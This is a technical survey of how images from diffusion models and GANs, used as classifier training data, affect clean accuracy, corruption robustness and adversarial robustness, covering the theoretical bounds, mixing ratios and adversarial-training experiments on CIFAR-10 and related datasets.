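# Generated Images as Training Data for Robust Image Classifiers: Evidence and Failure Modes

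## Generated training images and the kinds of robustness

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". It learns from a training set of labelled pictures. These used to be photographs, but they can now also come from generative models, which learn the statistics of an image collection and then produce similar images. A generated image is a training picture that such a model (the generator) has made from scratch or edited.

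Researchers add generated images to training data for two reasons. First, labelled photographs cost money, and in fields such as medicine privacy rules can make them unavailable. Second, more varied training images might make classifiers more robust. A classifier that does well on ordinary test images often fails when someone adds a little noise, changes the background or deliberately makes small changes to the pixel values.

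*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) showed that generated images can improve one kind of robustness, a classifier's accuracy under deliberate attack. For years before that, the common view was that generated images lacked the variety to train better classifiers. The paper used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. Among classifiers that used no extra photographs, generated images raised the best published accuracy under attack from 57.14% to 66.10%. Results since then have been mixed, and it is still unclear when generated images make a classifier more robust and when they do nothing or harm.

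### One image from label to classifier

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) built a pipeline that generates training images for CIFAR-10. To get more frog images, for example, the pipeline gives the label "frog" to a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains.

The model learns this by practising on spoiled photographs. In the standard version, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), training takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise n:

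x_t = a_t x₀ + b_t n, with a_t² + b_t² = 1.

At t = 0 the image is clean, and at the last step T it is almost entirely noise. The network receives the noisy image, the step number and the label, and predicts the noise. Training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise that was added. To make a new frog image, the sampler starts with pure noise, removes part of the noise the network predicts, and repeats. The original procedure takes hundreds or thousands of steps, while the newer model that Wang and colleagues used, the elucidating diffusion model (EDM), takes about 20.

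Many generators also use guidance, an extra term during sampling that steers the image towards a class, a written prompt or some other goal. In the commonest form, classifier-free guidance, the network makes two predictions at each step, one with the label and one without, and the sampler uses

(1 + w) × (prediction with label) − w × (prediction without label).

With w = 0, the label acts alone. A larger w makes images more typical of their class but usually reduces variety, which matters if the goal is varied training data.

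Our frog image may be filtered out at the next stage. Wang and colleagues generated 5 million images, scored each one with an ordinary classifier, and kept the top-scoring 20% in each class. This removes mislabelled images, but it also favours images that the scoring classifier already classifies easily. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) studies classifiers that come with a proof that no sufficiently small change to an image can alter their answer. It drew on the same images but selected its million at random to avoid favouring easy ones. Wang and colleagues filtered only at the one-million size, so their comparisons between 1 million and 50 million images change the selection as well as the amount.

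The remaining frog image keeps the label used to generate it. Gowal and colleagues used a generator that took no class as input, so a separate classifier had to label each image afterwards. That classifier's mistakes are another source of label error.

The generated images are then mixed with real ones. In each epoch (one round of training), Wang and colleagues' classifier trains on 15,000 real images and 35,000 generated ones. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) distinguish four designs in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*: add all generated images to the real ones; discard the real ones and train only on the generated images; swap each real image, with a fixed probability, for one of its own generated variants; or swap it for any image from the whole generated pool. Adding all the generated images keeps all the reliable labels, but with five generated images per real one,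 it makes the training set six times as large. Swapping keeps the size constant but sometimes replaces a good image with a bad one.

Papers report the amount of generated data in several ways. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, define the mixing ratio α as the number of generated images per real image, so the generated share of the training set is α/(1 + α). The share is 50% when α = 1 and 80% when α = 4. A mixture of 35,000 generated and 15,000 real images has α ≈ 2.33 and a generated share of 70%. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes the same mixture as a "ratio of 0.3", meaning three original images for every seven generated. Gowal and colleagues would write α = 0.3, since their α weights the real images, and Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption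 Robustness*, would write λ = 0.7. The pool of generated images can also be much larger than the share suggests. Wang and colleagues had a million generated images and 50,000 real ones, but drew only 35,000 of the generated images per epoch.

Once the images are mixed, the classifier trains much as it would on photographs. It predicts a label for each picture in a small batch, then adjusts its weights to reduce the error. In adversarial training, which Wang and colleagues used, the classifier trains on pictures deliberately perturbed to mislead it.

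### What the generator learned from

Two generated frogs can look alike and still carry very different information, depending on what the generator saw before it made them.

Some generators learn only from the classifier's own training set. Kua and Song used four types of generator, all of this kind, and Wang and colleagues also used only this kind for CIFAR-10. Because these generators add no new photographs, any improvement in the classifier must come from presenting the same photographs in new forms or from the assumptions about images built into the generator's design. Kua and Song say they cannot separate the two.

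Other generators were trained on outside data, meaning images that are not in the classifier's training set. Stable Diffusion, the usual choice, was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. It works on a compressed version of the image, which saves computation, and takes a text prompt instead of a class number. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) describes one recipe that joins the class name, a broader category and a place, which would give prompts like "tench, fish inside a harbour". A gain from such images combines the benefit of generating images with the benefit of the generator's outside data.

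Training the generator on outside data can improve robustness more than adding images from a generator trained only on the original dataset. Wang and colleagues tested both on TinyImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, the standard collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy under attack was 21.56% without generated images, 23.40% with images from a generator trained on TinyImageNet alone, and 31.30% with images from a generator trained on all of ImageNet. The last two runs also used different mixtures of real and generated images, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of outside data, but the difference in mixture is unlikely to explain most of it.

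A third source is edited photographs. The most common technique, SDEdit, adds some noise to a real picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. A strength s between 0 and 1 sets how much noise is added, so with T steps in total, denoising starts from step sT. A low s returns something close to the original. At s = 0.9, which Li and colleagues used for several methods, the result may keep little more than the rough layout. Another tool, InstructPix2Pix, follows a written instruction, such as to change the season or painting style. The edited picture usually keeps the original's label, which is safe as long as the edit doesn't change the object. Edits made with a model like Stable Diffusion also count as outside data, even though each picture began as one of the classifier's own training images.

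### How close the pictures are to real ones

The usual yardstick for a generator is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through a fixed network (Inception) that turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features. It then compares the averages m and m′ of the two sets and their covariances C and C′, which describe how the features spread and vary together:

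FID = ‖m − m′‖² + tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is closer, and two sets with identical averages and covariances score zero. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues quote 3.17 for DDPM and 1.97 for EDM, whose pictures they could not tell apart by eye. Kua and Song's weakest generator, a variational autoencoder that produces blurry images, scored 113.9.

FID misses some flaws that matter for training. It ignores labels, so labelling a flawless image of a cat "dog" does not worsen the score. A generator that copied its training photographs would score almost perfectly but add no variety. Experiments do not all agree on whether a low FID predicts that images will be useful for training.

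### Kinds of robustness

Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images, from the same source as the training set, that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage it labels correctly when the images have been altered, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how they were altered.

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to withstand image changes computed to cause a mistake. The attacker may add any perturbation δ whose size stays within a limit ε. Under the ℓ∞ measure, size is the largest change to any single value. A digital image stores three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255 lets each value move by up to 8, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. People barely notice changes this small. The ℓ2 measure is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so an attacker can change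 a few values a lot or many values slightly. The usual ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 128/255, which allows a change of 128 to one value or about 2.3 to each of the image's 3,072 values.

An image counts as correct only if the attack finds no perturbation that causes a misclassification, but a better attack might still find one. Published figures are therefore upper bounds on true robustness, so most recent work uses AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Results also depend on the maximum perturbation size. Singh and colleagues attack ordinary classifiers at 1/255, so their percentages are not comparable with results at 8/255.

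Corruption robustness concerns accidental image degradation, such as noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression. Siedel and colleagues use a definition that Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed in 2019, the probability of a correct answer averaged over a set of corruptions. Adversarial robustness instead concerns the worst case for each image. A classifier can handle random noise well and still misclassify an image after a tiny perturbation computed to fool it.

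Robustness to natural distribution shift is a classifier's ability to stay accurate on unaltered images that differ from its training images in background, viewpoint, style or camera. For example, a classifier trained on catalogue photographs might be tested on photographs taken in people's kitchens. The best-known test sets all use ImageNet classes.

| Test set | What it contains | What it tests |
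|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet test photographs with software-made noise, blur, weather and compression | Common corruptions |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that collectors picked because an existing classifier got them wrong | Natural shift, hard cases |
| ImageNet-R | Cartoons, sketches and other renditions | Natural shift, style |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white drawings | Natural shift, style |
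| ObjectNet | Household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places | Natural shift, viewpoint and background |

CIFAR-10-C and TinyImageNet-C apply the ImageNet-C treatment to smaller images.

Whether a test set counts as a shift also depends on the generator's training data. Cartoons and sketches are plentiful on the internet, and Singh and colleagues suspect that a web-trained generator's data already covers much of what ImageNet-R contains. A good score on ImageNet-R may therefore reflect that coverage more than the classifier's ability to handle unfamiliar images.

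The same studies often measure calibration and out-of-distribution detection, which are distinct from robust accuracy but also affect whether one can trust a classifier in use. Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Out-of-distribution detection is a classifier's ability to flag a picture that belongs to none of its classes, usually by reporting low confidence.

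### Why clean accuracy is not enough

Suppose two classifiers face the same 1,000 test photographs, first as they are and then with added noise. The figures are invented.

| Training set | Correct on clean images | Correct on noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 800 (80%) | 600 (60%) |
| Real and generated images | 840 (84%) | 560 (56%) |

If a study reported only the first column, the generated images would look like a success. This pattern can arise when the generated images are all sharp and clean. The classifier then learns to rely on fine detail, which helps until noise removes that detail.

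In practice, a classifier with higher clean accuracy can also do worse on corrupted images. Singh and colleagues compared classifiers trained on 16 million generated images each, with different styles of prompt. The classifier trained on images generated from detailed captions reached 60% clean accuracy, and the one trained on images from a set of short templates ("high-quality photo of" a class) reached 55%. Under common corruptions, the first kept 44% of its clean accuracy and the second kept 54%, which means they classified roughly 26% and 30% of corrupted images correctly.

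Singh and colleagues report robustness as a fraction of clean accuracy. A classifier can score higher on this measure while classifying fewer altered images correctly. For example, a classifier whose accuracy falls from 40% on clean images to 30% on altered ones keeps 75% of its accuracy, while one that falls from 80% to 56% keeps only 70%.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

The natural comparison is with a real-only baseline, which uses the same classifier and recipe without generated images. This comparison can mislead because adding images usually means more training. Kua and Song fix the number of epochs, so at α = 8 their classifiers take about nine times as many optimizer steps (weight updates, each on one batch) as the baseline. On CIFAR-10, that is about 3,160 steps per epoch, compared with 350. Part of any gain may come from these extra steps. Wang and colleagues keep each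 epoch at 50,000 images regardless of the size of the generated pool, but their runs range from 400 to 2,400 epochs, so not every pair of their results is matched for the amount of training.

Traditional augmentation, which applies crops, flips, colour changes, rotations and other rule-based changes to real photographs, is a low-compute alternative to generated images. Kua and Song tested it with the same number of added images and the same number of steps, and it achieved most of the largest gains in clean accuracy. I think this is the most useful control in their design, because a study that compares generated images only with plain, lightly augmented photographs does not show that a generator is necessary.

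Training results also vary by chance because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. Wang and colleagues repeated one configuration five times and found a spread of only 0.12 points in accuracy under attack, but they lacked the resources to repeat the rest. Kua and Song average three runs throughout, and the standard deviation reached 1.80 points in their least stable case, a small set of skin images. However, they trained each generator only once per dataset and training-set size, so their averages do not account for chance variation in training the generator. Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs in their main comparisons, which tends to overstate the performance of every method, especially those whose results vary most between runs.

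Class balance can be an unnoticed difference between training sets. In that skin-image set, one class makes up 67% of the photographs, and Kua and Song added equal numbers of generated images per class. Adding them therefore changed the proportions of the diagnoses as well as the number of images.

The last control concerns validation images, which researchers normally set aside from the training set and use to choose settings such as the mixing ratio. If the generator learned from the whole training set, its output resembles the validation images too closely, and a classifier trained on that output scores too well on them. Siedel and colleagues found this problem in their own tuning and concluded that it led them to overestimate the best share of generated images. Kua and Song set aside a tenth of the training photographs and train no generator on them.

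## What theory says about adding generated images

Adding generated images to a training set has two opposing effects. The larger set makes the classifier depend less on the quirks of one limited collection of photographs, but it also represents the real world less faithfully because no generator reproduces real images perfectly. *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* (Zheng, Wu and Li, 2023) combines the two effects in one inequality, which Kua and Song extended in 2026. Both works deal with clean accuracy, and applying their results to robustness requires further steps.

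### The gap between training and test error

Zheng and colleagues studied the generalization error, the difference between a classifier's average loss on its training set and its expected loss on new real images. Part of this gap exists because the training mixture differs from real images. That part is at most

α/(1+α) × M × d_TV,

where α/(1+α) is the generated share of the training set, M is the largest possible loss on one image, and d_TV is the total variation distance between real and generated images. This distance is the largest difference in probability that any single property can show. If 1% of real pictures and 6% of generated ones are too blurred to recognise, the distance is at least 0.05. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

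The rest of the gap exists because the training set is only a finite sample of the mixture. Generating more images shrinks this part but does not reduce the distance, so the outcome depends on how quickly the generator improves with more photographs. For a classifier with sufficiently stable training and no generated images, the guaranteed bound on the gap shrinks roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of photographs, so four times as many photographs halve it. Generated images give a faster rate only if the distance shrinks faster than 1/√m.

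For generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network trained to detect its fakes, the available estimate of the distance between generated and real images shrinks only as about (log m/m)^¼, where m is the number of photographs. Quadrupling the number of photographs therefore divides the estimate by at most 1.4. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GAN images do little for a classifier trained on many photographs, but can help one that has few and overfits badly. They proved upper limits on the error but no matching lower limits, so an actual classifier could do better than these limits suggest.

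A simulation in the paper supports the small-data case but also shows a weakness of the measure. It used two overlapping clouds of points, one per class. With 10 real points in 100 dimensions, adding up to 50 generated points per real one clearly narrowed the gap between training and test error. However, the classifier is an average of the labelled points, and the generated points scatter around averages of the same 10 real ones, so they add almost no information. The gap probably narrowed because training error rose rather than because the classifier improved.

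Their CIFAR-10 experiments measured test accuracy directly. Zheng and colleagues trained classifiers with and without standard crops and flips, using the crops and flips as a stand-in for a larger training set. These are the results for ResNet-50, a common convolutional network:

| Images added to the 50,000 photographs | Test accuracy without crops and flips | Test accuracy with crops and flips |
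|---|---|---|
| None | 82.85% | 94.69% |
| 1 million from cDCGAN, an early GAN | 85.20% | 92.63% |
| 1 million from StyleGAN2-ADA, a much better GAN | 91.61% | 94.28% |
| 1 million from EDM, a diffusion model | 96.64% | 97.74% |

Both GANs helped the overfitting classifier and slightly harmed the other, which fits the theory. The diffusion images, taken from the pool that Wang, Pang and colleagues had released, helped both classifiers. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the distance shrinks faster for diffusion models than for GANs, but they do not prove it.

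### The excess-risk bound

A small gap between training and test error does not make a classifier accurate, since one that guesses at random has almost no gap. Kua and Song therefore bound the excess risk, which is how far a classifier's expected loss on real images, R, lies above the lowest value that any classifier of the same type could reach. Write f_α for the classifier trained with mixing ratio α, f* for the best classifier of its type, and n for the number of real images. With probability at least 1 − δ,

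R(f_α) − R(f*) ≲ 2α/(1+α) · M · d_TV + M · √(log(1/δ) / ((1+α)n)) + stability terms + dependence term + training error.

The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The parts work as follows.

- The distance term grows with α. Its weight rises from 0 with no generated images towards 2 as they swamp the real ones.
- The sample-size term falls with α, because the training set grows to (1+α)n images.
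- The stability terms depend on how much the loss on any one image can change when someone replaces a single training image. An algorithm is β-stable if this change never exceeds β.
- The dependence term reflects the fact that the generator learned from the same photographs as the classifier. It grows with the effect that replacing one photograph has on the distribution of the generated images, and it vanishes if the generator never saw the photographs.
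- The training error, or empirical risk, is the classifier's average loss on the mixture itself.

The factor of 2 comes from the proof, which goes from the trained classifier's true error to its training error, then to the best classifier's error on the same training set, and finally to the best classifier's true error. The first and last steps switch between real images and the mixture, and each adds α/(1+α) · M · d_TV. The middle step adds at most the training error.

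Kua and Song also use excess risk to explain why some classifiers have little to gain from generated images. The improvement is R(f_0) − R(f_α), where f_0 is the baseline trained only on real images. No classifier of this type can do better than f*, so the improvement is at most R(f_0) − R(f*), the baseline's excess risk, which is small if the baseline is already close to f*. The argument is sound, but it applies to any change in the training data, not just to adding generated images. It also gives only an upper limit, so a weak baseline may not improve at all.

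### A worked example

This example assumes that the loss counts mistakes, so M = 1, and sets α = 1 and δ = 0.05. It ignores the hidden constants and every term except distance and sample size. With 50,000 real images, doubling the training set with generated images lowers the sample-size term from √(log 20 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0077 to √(log 20 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0055, a drop of about 0.0023. The weight on the distance is 1 when α = 1, so the sum falls only if d_TV is below 0.0023. With 500 real images, the threshold is 0.023. Generated images can then be ten times further from real ones and still lower the sum, although a generator trained on 500 photographs will usually be worse.

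A distance limit of 0.0023 is extremely strict, because it means no property may differ in frequency between real and generated images by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. Kua and Song's closest CIFAR-10 generator had a distance of at least 0.03 by their estimate, more than ten times the limit, yet at α = 1 its images raised the accuracy of three of their four classifiers by 2.8 to 4.2 points. The calculation's numbers can't be taken literally, since they would have ruled out these gains.

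In Zheng and colleagues' original version of the bound, the sample-size term is proportional to (1+√α)/(1+α), which equals 1 at both α = 0 and α = 1. The benefit of 0.0023 appears only after Kua and Song replace this expression with a simpler one that is up to √2 times smaller, which ≲ permits. The stability terms are a bigger problem. When the loss counts mistakes, the only guaranteed stability value is β = 1, and with 50,000 real images one of the terms then comes to about 190, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Kua and Song therefore use the bound to interpret trends (generated images should help more when the generator is closer to the real data or when real images are scarce), not to predict the size of a gain.

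### Is there a best mixing ratio?

The distance and sample-size terms cannot identify a best amount of generated data. Write c for the sample-size term at α = 0, keep M = 1, and let u = 1/√(1+α), which falls from 1 towards 0 as α grows. The sum of the two terms becomes

c·u + 2·d_TV·(1 − u²).

This function of u is arch-shaped, so its lowest point is always at one end. The best choice is to add no generated images if d_TV is above c/2, and an unlimited number if it is below.

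Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, identified the same fault in classical bounds and changed the set-up to avoid it. They assume the generator can supply unlimited images. They weight the average loss on generated images by λ, roughly the generated share of the training set, and the average loss on real images by 1 − λ. They also use Wasserstein distance instead of d_TV. It is roughly how far real images would have to move to become generated ones, with the two sets matched to keep that movement as small as possible. If the only difference were the same invisible mark on every generated image, d_TV would be 1, but the Wasserstein distance would be tiny.

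Their bound adds λ times the Wasserstein distance to (1 − λ) times a term for unstable training, which shrinks as λ grows. For a given distance, the total is U-shaped in λ, so adding generated data helps up to a point and then hurts. A perfect generator would justify training only on generated data. They also derived how the best mixing ratio scales in a simpler model, kernel regression (a method of fitting smooth curves). The ratio falls as the generator gets worse and as the amount of real data grows. With the smoothness setting r = 2 from their illustration, ten times as many real examples reduce it by a factor of about 1.7.

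Shidani and colleagues tested the U shape by training a network to outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, using 100 real scans and between 0.25 and 8 generated images per real one. The validation loss fell and then rose as they added more generated images. The rise was sharper when they stopped the diffusion model early, which left noise in the images. These results support the general U shape in a segmentation task, and they report the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

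The numerical prediction is much less convincing. The theory gave a best ratio of 1.958, close to the observed 2, but only when image variance was measured in raw colour units. After the usual rescaling, the same formula gave 0.12. Kua and Song's advice to add up to about twice as many generated images as real ones is therefore supported mainly by the experiments, and it does not hold for every dataset. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was still rising at α = 8 for three of their four classifiers.

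### Kua and Song's experiments

Kua and Song trained four network designs, or backbones: two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and the newer ConvNeXt-V2) and two transformers (ViT and Swin-T), which compare patches of an image with one another. The six datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), DermaMNIST (skin lesions) and BloodMNIST (blood cells). The generated images came from a variational autoencoder (VAE), two closely related diffusion models (DDPM and VP-SDE), and a flow-matching model, which learns a velocity that carries noise towards images. None of the generators or classifiers used outside data. The mixing ratio ranged from 0.2 to 8 when they used all the real images, and up to 1 when they used 20% to 80% of them.

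The effect of adding VP-SDE images depends on the backbone and the dataset. Each cell gives clean accuracy without generated images and at α = 8.

| Backbone | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | DermaMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.85 → 94.43 | 76.66 → 76.25 | 95.07 → 94.62 | 78.35 → 82.83 |
| Swin-T | 87.67 → 93.12 | 58.66 → 71.73 | 92.90 → 93.88 | 77.34 → 75.43 |
| ViT | 85.44 → 92.73 | 58.69 → 72.02 | 93.72 → 94.10 | 77.64 → 75.66 |
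| ConvNeXt-V2 | 82.52 → 91.94 | 41.92 → 66.41 | 92.47 → 93.55 | 74.13 → 72.80 |

On both CIFAR datasets, the most accurate backbone, ResNet-18, gained the least from generated images, and the least accurate, ConvNeXt-V2, gained the most, up to 24.49 points on CIFAR-100. This is consistent with the argument that less accurate classifiers have more room to improve. Even with generated images, none of the other three backbones was as accurate as ResNet-18 trained on photographs alone. On MNIST, where every baseline was above 99%, VP-SDE images changed accuracy by less than half a point.

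The order was reversed on DermaMNIST, where ResNet-18 had the highest starting accuracy and gained 4.48 points, while the other three models lost accuracy. DDPM images reduced accuracy more there, by 5.02 points for ViT and 4.80 for ConvNeXt-V2. Kua and Song note that training error was largest on this dataset, and they cannot separate the effect of the changed class balance from the effect of image quality.

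High baseline accuracy also does not fully explain why ResNet-18 failed to gain on CIFAR-10. At α = 2, Kua and Song's three better generators lowered its accuracy from 94.85% to between 94.24% and 94.58%. When Zheng and colleagues added the same proportion of EDM images to a ResNet-18 that started at 94.40%, its accuracy rose to 96.15%. The two studies used different training recipes, but their images also differed in quality. Kua and Song's best CIFAR-10 generator had an FID of 6.7, against about 2 for EDM. ResNet-18 evidently had room to improve, and the better generator probably made the difference. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025), which also studies generators without outside data, found gains from an already strong baseline too. In its experiments, matching the gain from extra real images always took more generated images than real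 ones, and each further batch of generated images helped less.

#### Detecting a difference from real images

Nobody can compute d_TV for real photographs, but any classifier gives a lower bound on it. If a classifier mislabels 5% of real images and 15% of generated ones, d_TV is at least 0.10. For each generator, Kua and Song measured this difference for 36 classifiers and kept the largest.

| Dataset | VAE | DDPM | VP-SDE | Flow matching |
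|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| DermaMNIST | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| BloodMNIST | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Generators with a larger detected discrepancy tended to help less on five of the six datasets. The exception was Fashion-MNIST, where all four values were similar and accuracy barely changed. On MNIST, the VAE's detected discrepancy was a better guide to its effect on accuracy than its FID. The VAE had by far the worst FID, 20.9 against 8.0 or less for the others, but its detected discrepancy was only 0.03. At α = 1, ResNet-18 reached 99.64% accuracy with VAE images, slightly above the 99.58% baseline, but only 99.25% with DDPM images.

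The association is weaker than "five of six" suggests. On the CIFAR datasets it comes mostly from the VAE, which is far worse than the other three generators. Among those three, DDPM had a larger detected discrepancy than VP-SDE, yet at α = 8 it gave higher accuracy in six of eight comparisons and tied in one. On DermaMNIST the VAE and DDPM both had a detected discrepancy of 0.40, but at α = 8 ViT gained 0.33 points with VAE images and lost 5.02 with DDPM images. Kua and Song also warn that part of the association may arise because the discrepancy and the gain are calculated partly from the same test errors.

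On DermaMNIST, the lower limit can also be far below the true total variation distance. The change in class balance alone puts the true distance above 0.5 for every generator, but the estimates for VP-SDE and flow matching are less than half that value. A large distance is not necessarily harmful, since traditional augmentation changes the balance in the same way and still improved all four backbones at α = 8, by 0.76 to 2.44 points.

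#### Less real data, and the traditional alternative

With fewer real images, the sample-size term leaves more room for improvement, but the generator also has fewer images to learn from. On CIFAR-10, generated images helped more when real ones were scarce. With 20% of the photographs, adding VP-SDE images at α = 1 raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 84.20% to 86.26%, whereas adding them to the full set lowered it. ConvNeXt-V2 gained 9.97 points with 20% of the photographs, compared with 4.24 with all of them. The detected discrepancy rose from 0.03 with the full set to 0.13 with the smaller one. On CIFAR-100, the effect of using fewer photographs differed by backbone, and ConvNeXt-V2's gain shrank from 9.51 points to 2.42.

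At α = 1, with all the photographs and equal optimizer steps, traditional augmentation gave 47% to 74% of the best generator's gain for the three weaker backbones on the CIFAR datasets. For example, ConvNeXt-V2 on CIFAR-100 rose from 41.92% to 46.55% with traditional augmentation and to 51.43% with VP-SDE images. A diffusion model gave these backbones their highest accuracy at any mixing ratio. For ResNet-18 at α = 1, traditional augmentation beat all four generators on both CIFAR datasets. A large part of the benefit therefore comes from longer training on more varied images, which does not require a generator.

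### From clean accuracy to robustness

Kua and Song measured only clean accuracy. They did not attack their classifiers, corrupt the test images or test on photographs from a new source, so the gains above are not gains in robustness.

Part of the theory extends easily to adversarial robustness. If we replace the loss on an image with the worst loss an attacker can cause by changing the image within the limit ε, the loss still lies between 0 and M, which is all the proof of the distance term needs. The stability terms are harder to extend, because someone would have to show that adversarial training is stable under this new loss. Zheng and colleagues note that the classical stability condition can fail in modern settings, citing a study of adversarial training. The newer theorem they build on has a weaker condition, but someone would still have to verify it. Training error under attack, which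 enters the bound directly, may also be large.

Classifiers have much more room to improve under attack than on clean images. ResNet-18 had a clean error of about 5% on CIFAR-10. Before Gowal and colleagues added generated images, the best published classifier trained without extra photographs had an error of about 43% under attack. Some of that error may be unavoidable for these networks, so the possible gain may be less than 43 percentage points.

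Shidani and colleagues extended their bound to corruptions and natural distribution shift, where the test images come from a different distribution than the real training images. The extended bound contains λ times the distance from the generated images to the test images, plus (1 − λ) times the distance from the real training images to the test images. Generated images are therefore most useful when they are closer to the test images than the real training images are. By this reasoning, sharp, clean generated images should do little to help a classifier on blurred or noisy test images, even if the generated images look realistic.

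The experiment trained a network on brain scans from one imaging contractor and tested it on scans from another. Adding generated scans helped considerably when they closely resembled the test contractor's, but when they were noisy, adding more real scans from the training contractor could work better. However, the generator had been trained on scans from the test contractor, so it had outside data from the same source as the test. A generator trained only on the classifier's own training photographs has no such information about a new hospital or camera.

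A direct test would train classifiers on Kua and Song's mixtures, keep traditional augmentation with the same number of optimizer steps as the control, and measure accuracy on adversarially attacked images, corrupted images, and photographs from a new source. Testing adversarial robustness would also require adversarially trained versions of the classifiers. The discrepancy measure would have to change too. For example, it could compare a classifier's error on corrupted real images with its error on equally corrupted generated images.

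## Experiments with adversarial training

Most of the evidence that generated images make a classifier harder to attack comes from adversarial training. The generated images provide more examples to perturb during training, but they do not replace the perturbations.

### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for network weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

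min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ).

Here f_θ is the classifier with weights θ, xᵢ is an image with label yᵢ, L is the loss, and δᵢ is a perturbation no larger than ε. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Gowal and colleagues extended the objective to a mixed training set. If g is the generated share, training minimizes

(1 − g) × (average worst-case loss on real images) + g × (average worst-case loss on generated images).

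Nobody can find the exact inner maximum for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

x′ ← Π(x′ + η · sign(∇L)).

The gradient ∇L shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The step moves every value by η in the direction that increases the loss, and Π then returns any value outside the permitted range to its edge. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255. A red value of 120 might rise to 122, 124, 126 and then 128, where it stays if the gradient keeps pointing upwards.

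With the settings that Wang and colleagues used for a million generated images, one round of the training loop goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of 512 images, about 154 real and 358 generated.
2. Perturb every image with ten PGD steps against the classifier's current weights.
3. Compute the loss and update the weights once.
4. Update a running average of the weights, which keeps 99.5% of its old value each time. This averaged network is the one they test.

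The second step dominates the cost, since it adds ten passes forwards and backwards through the network for every weight update.

Most of these studies use TRADES, a variant of the adversarial training objective. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image plus β times the difference between the classifier's predictions for the clean and perturbed images. A larger β normally increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. With a million generated images, Wang and colleagues found that raising β from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 92.46% to 91.12% and raised accuracy under attack from 62.32% to 63.35%. Raising β further to 8 lowered both.

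### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues showed in 2020 that during adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images peaks early and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. This pattern is called robust overfitting. Ordinary image classifiers usually keep improving with longer training, or at least do not get much worse. Researchers still debate the cause of robust overfitting, but a common explanation is that adversarial training is a harder task and the training set is too small for it.

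Wang and colleagues measured how the number of generated images changes this pattern. They trained a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 36 million weights, for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the standard test on this dataset.

| Generated images available | Best epoch | Accuracy at best epoch | Accuracy at last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
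| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 395 | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, the classifier lost nine points after epoch 91. By the end of training, it scored nearly 60 points higher on attacked training images than on attacked test images. With 500,000 generated images, the decline disappeared.

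Adding generated images makes memorizing harder because the classifier sees each image fewer times. In 400 epochs without generated images, it sees each photograph 400 times. When 70% of each epoch is generated, it sees each photograph about 120 times and each of a million generated images about 14 times. As the pool of generated images grew, accuracy on the training images fell and accuracy on the test images rose, as one would expect if the classifier were memorizing less.

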